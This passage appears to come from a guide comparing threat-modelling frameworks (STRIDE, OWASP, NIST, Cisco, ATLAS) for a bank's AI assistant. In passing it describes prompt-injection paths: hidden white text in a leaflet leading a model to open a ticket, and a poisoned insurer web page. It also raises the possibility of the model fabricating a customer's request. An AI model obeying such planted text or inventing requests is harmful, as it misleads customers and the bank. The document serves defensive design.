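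STRIDE is the oldest of the common alternatives. Engineers at Microsoft devised it in the late 1990s, and its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst checks each part and data flow in the drawing for threats of these six kinds. This requires no catalogue of known attacks, so it can reveal a problem that nobody has recorded.

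Repudiation, or denying having done something, is a good example. If a customer says she never asked the bank to change her address, the bank has to show whether she wrote the request, whether the model made it up, and what text she approved. Neither attack path led the team to these questions. But STRIDE is much less helpful for understanding how an attack works. A developer wouldn't learn from "tampering with a document" that white text in a leaflet can make a model open a ticket.

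OWASP publishes short lists of the main risks to language model applications and to agents. A developer can read one in an hour, which isn't true of the 178 ATLAS entries. OWASP's scoring project for agents also ranks ten core risks by severity, as judged by experts. Tool misuse and access control violations, the two main faults in the bank's first design, are near the top. A team can use the ranking to decide where to start, although it doesn't measure how often attacks occur.

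NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November that concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is useful for comparing what an intruder needs for each path. The stolen-login attack requires a password and some persistence, while the poisoned-document attack requires control of an insurer's web page and a good guess at how the bank's assistant works. The terms may still change, since NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

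The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's earlier taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field, and offers Cisco's own framework to unite them. The criticism is fair, but a small team would struggle to apply another large classification. It could get most of the benefit by applying STRIDE to its drawing of the system, checking its design against an OWASP list, and using ATLAS and ATT&CK to work out the details of the two or three attack paths that worry it most.
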